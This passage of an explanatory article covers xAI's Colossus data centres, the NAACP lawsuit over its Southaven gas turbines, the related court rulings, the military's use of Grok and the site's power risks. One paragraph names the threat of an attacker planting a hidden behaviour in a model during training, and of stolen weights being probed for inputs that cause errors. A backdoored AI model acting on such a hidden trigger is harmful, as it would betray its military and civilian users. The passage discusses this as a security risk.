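xAI went further. In a brief to a federal appeals court on October 12, it wrote that the military was relying on Grok for targeting in "an ongoing military conflict". It also warned that, if the NAACP won its injunction, "the Grok tool would effectively cease to function", according to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Tells Court Military Uses Grok for Targeting* (2026). This may be true of the Grok that the public uses, which needs xAI's machines for every answer. There is no obvious reason why it should be true of a copy on a classified network.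 By putting the two statements in the same brief, xAI made the danger to the military look more immediate than Stanley had described it.

The military connection still makes security at Colossus more important. Stanley, quoted by Common Dreams, describes the Grok Gov Model as a derivative of xAI's commercial products. A foreign intelligence service that stole the commercial weights could study a model closely related to the military's and look for inputs that cause errors. An attacker who altered a model during training at Colossus 2 might also get a hidden behavior into the military version without access to a classified network. The Pentagon presumably tests what it receives, but nobody has a reliable method for finding such a behavior in a large model.

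The government's filing may also have made the site a more attractive target. Anyone at war with the United States can now read in a public court record that shutting down the data center would slow the development of targeting software. Before the filing, the only publicly known plan to attack Colossus came from a man angry with Musk and Trump.

Members of Congress have questioned the military's use of Grok for other reasons. In September 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about the Pentagon's contract with xAI, worth up to $200 million. She was mainly concerned about Grok's false and offensive answers, and about whether Musk had benefited from the access to government data he had while leading DOGE. Those are reasonable questions about a supplier, but answering them wouldn't reveal much about physical access to Colossus.

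### What the court decided

The Justice Department argued that the Clean Air Act gives the government the right to join any citizen's suit, and that this includes the right to end the suit, whatever the government's reasons. It also told the court that judges shouldn't review those reasons. This legal argument didn't depend on Stanley's declaration.

Judge Debra Brown ruled on October 19 that the head of the Environmental Protection Agency could join the case but had no power to dismiss it. The government had already appealed in September, before she issued a written decision, and the appeals court refused to pause the case, according to The Dispute Index's *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit* (2026). Brown therefore did not need to decide whether Grok is as important as Stanley claims in the declaration.

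On October 30 Brown also rejected xAI's own request to dismiss the suit. xAI had argued that the turbines were mobile and so needed no permit, a view Mississippi's regulator shared. The turbines stand on trailers, but Greenberg Traurig notes that each weighs more than 200,000 pounds and is about as long as two semi-trailers. Brown held that they "are not 'mobile sources'" under the state's federally approved air pollution plan (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit*, 2026). She rejected one of xAI's main defenses but did not decide whether the company had broken the law.

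The penalties alone do not threaten the site. The NAACP is asking for $124,426 per day of violation, which is less than two minutes of Anthropic's rent at the full rate. The court could count several violations a day, but even dozens would cost much less than leaving the machines idle. An order to turn off the turbines would be a more serious threat.

### Keeping the power on

xAI brought the turbines to Southaven to supplement the grid connection at Colossus 2, according to Latitude Media. In practice they seem to carry a large part of the load, since the first cluster apparently started only when the turbines were ready. If xAI's warning about Grok is accurate, the grid couldn't keep the service running without them. A company fighting an injunction has an incentive to exaggerate, though, and it could presumably keep some machines on with whatever power the grid supplies.

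Generating its own electricity protects xAI from blackouts on the public grid and from a utility's requests that large customers cut back during a cold spell. But xAI also has to guard a power plant, including its fuel lines, control systems and connection to the data center. Having dozens of turbines helps when one breaks down, but not when a loss of gas, a fault in the controls or a judge's order stops them all.

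These interruptions differ mainly in how much warning xAI would get. A judge can set a date, which would give xAI time to save its work and move some of it elsewhere. xAI's brief describes a "sudden power loss" affecting hundreds of millions of users, which sounds more like an accident or an attack. Batteries can cover a short outage and let the computers shut down in an orderly way, but they can't replace a power plant for a day.

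xAI's dependence on temporary turbines should decrease. xAI says a state order sets a retirement date for each of them and that the company has already removed nearly a dozen. Mississippi approved permits for permanent turbines in March 2026. These would remove the main legal risk in the NAACP's suit, but the physical risk would remain because they would still burn gas in Southaven. To reduce that risk, xAI would need a larger grid connection or a second source of fuel.

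In an outage, xAI would lose much of its training capacity, and Grok would slow down or stop. Anthropic's machines at Colossus 1 don't depend on the Southaven plant, and the company could send some of the requests from Colossus 2 to Amazon's or Google's data centers if they had spare capacity. But Anthropic had rented from SpaceX because it was short of capacity, so Claude's users would probably face slower answers and tighter limits.

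xAI has used these tenants as an argument for keeping the turbines on. In its October brief it told the appeals court that the Southaven facilities also support Claude and Gemini. This put the government in a slightly awkward position. Earlier in 2026 the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, which a federal judge found to be unlawful retaliation, and now the Justice Department was fighting to protect a power supply that Claude partly depended on.
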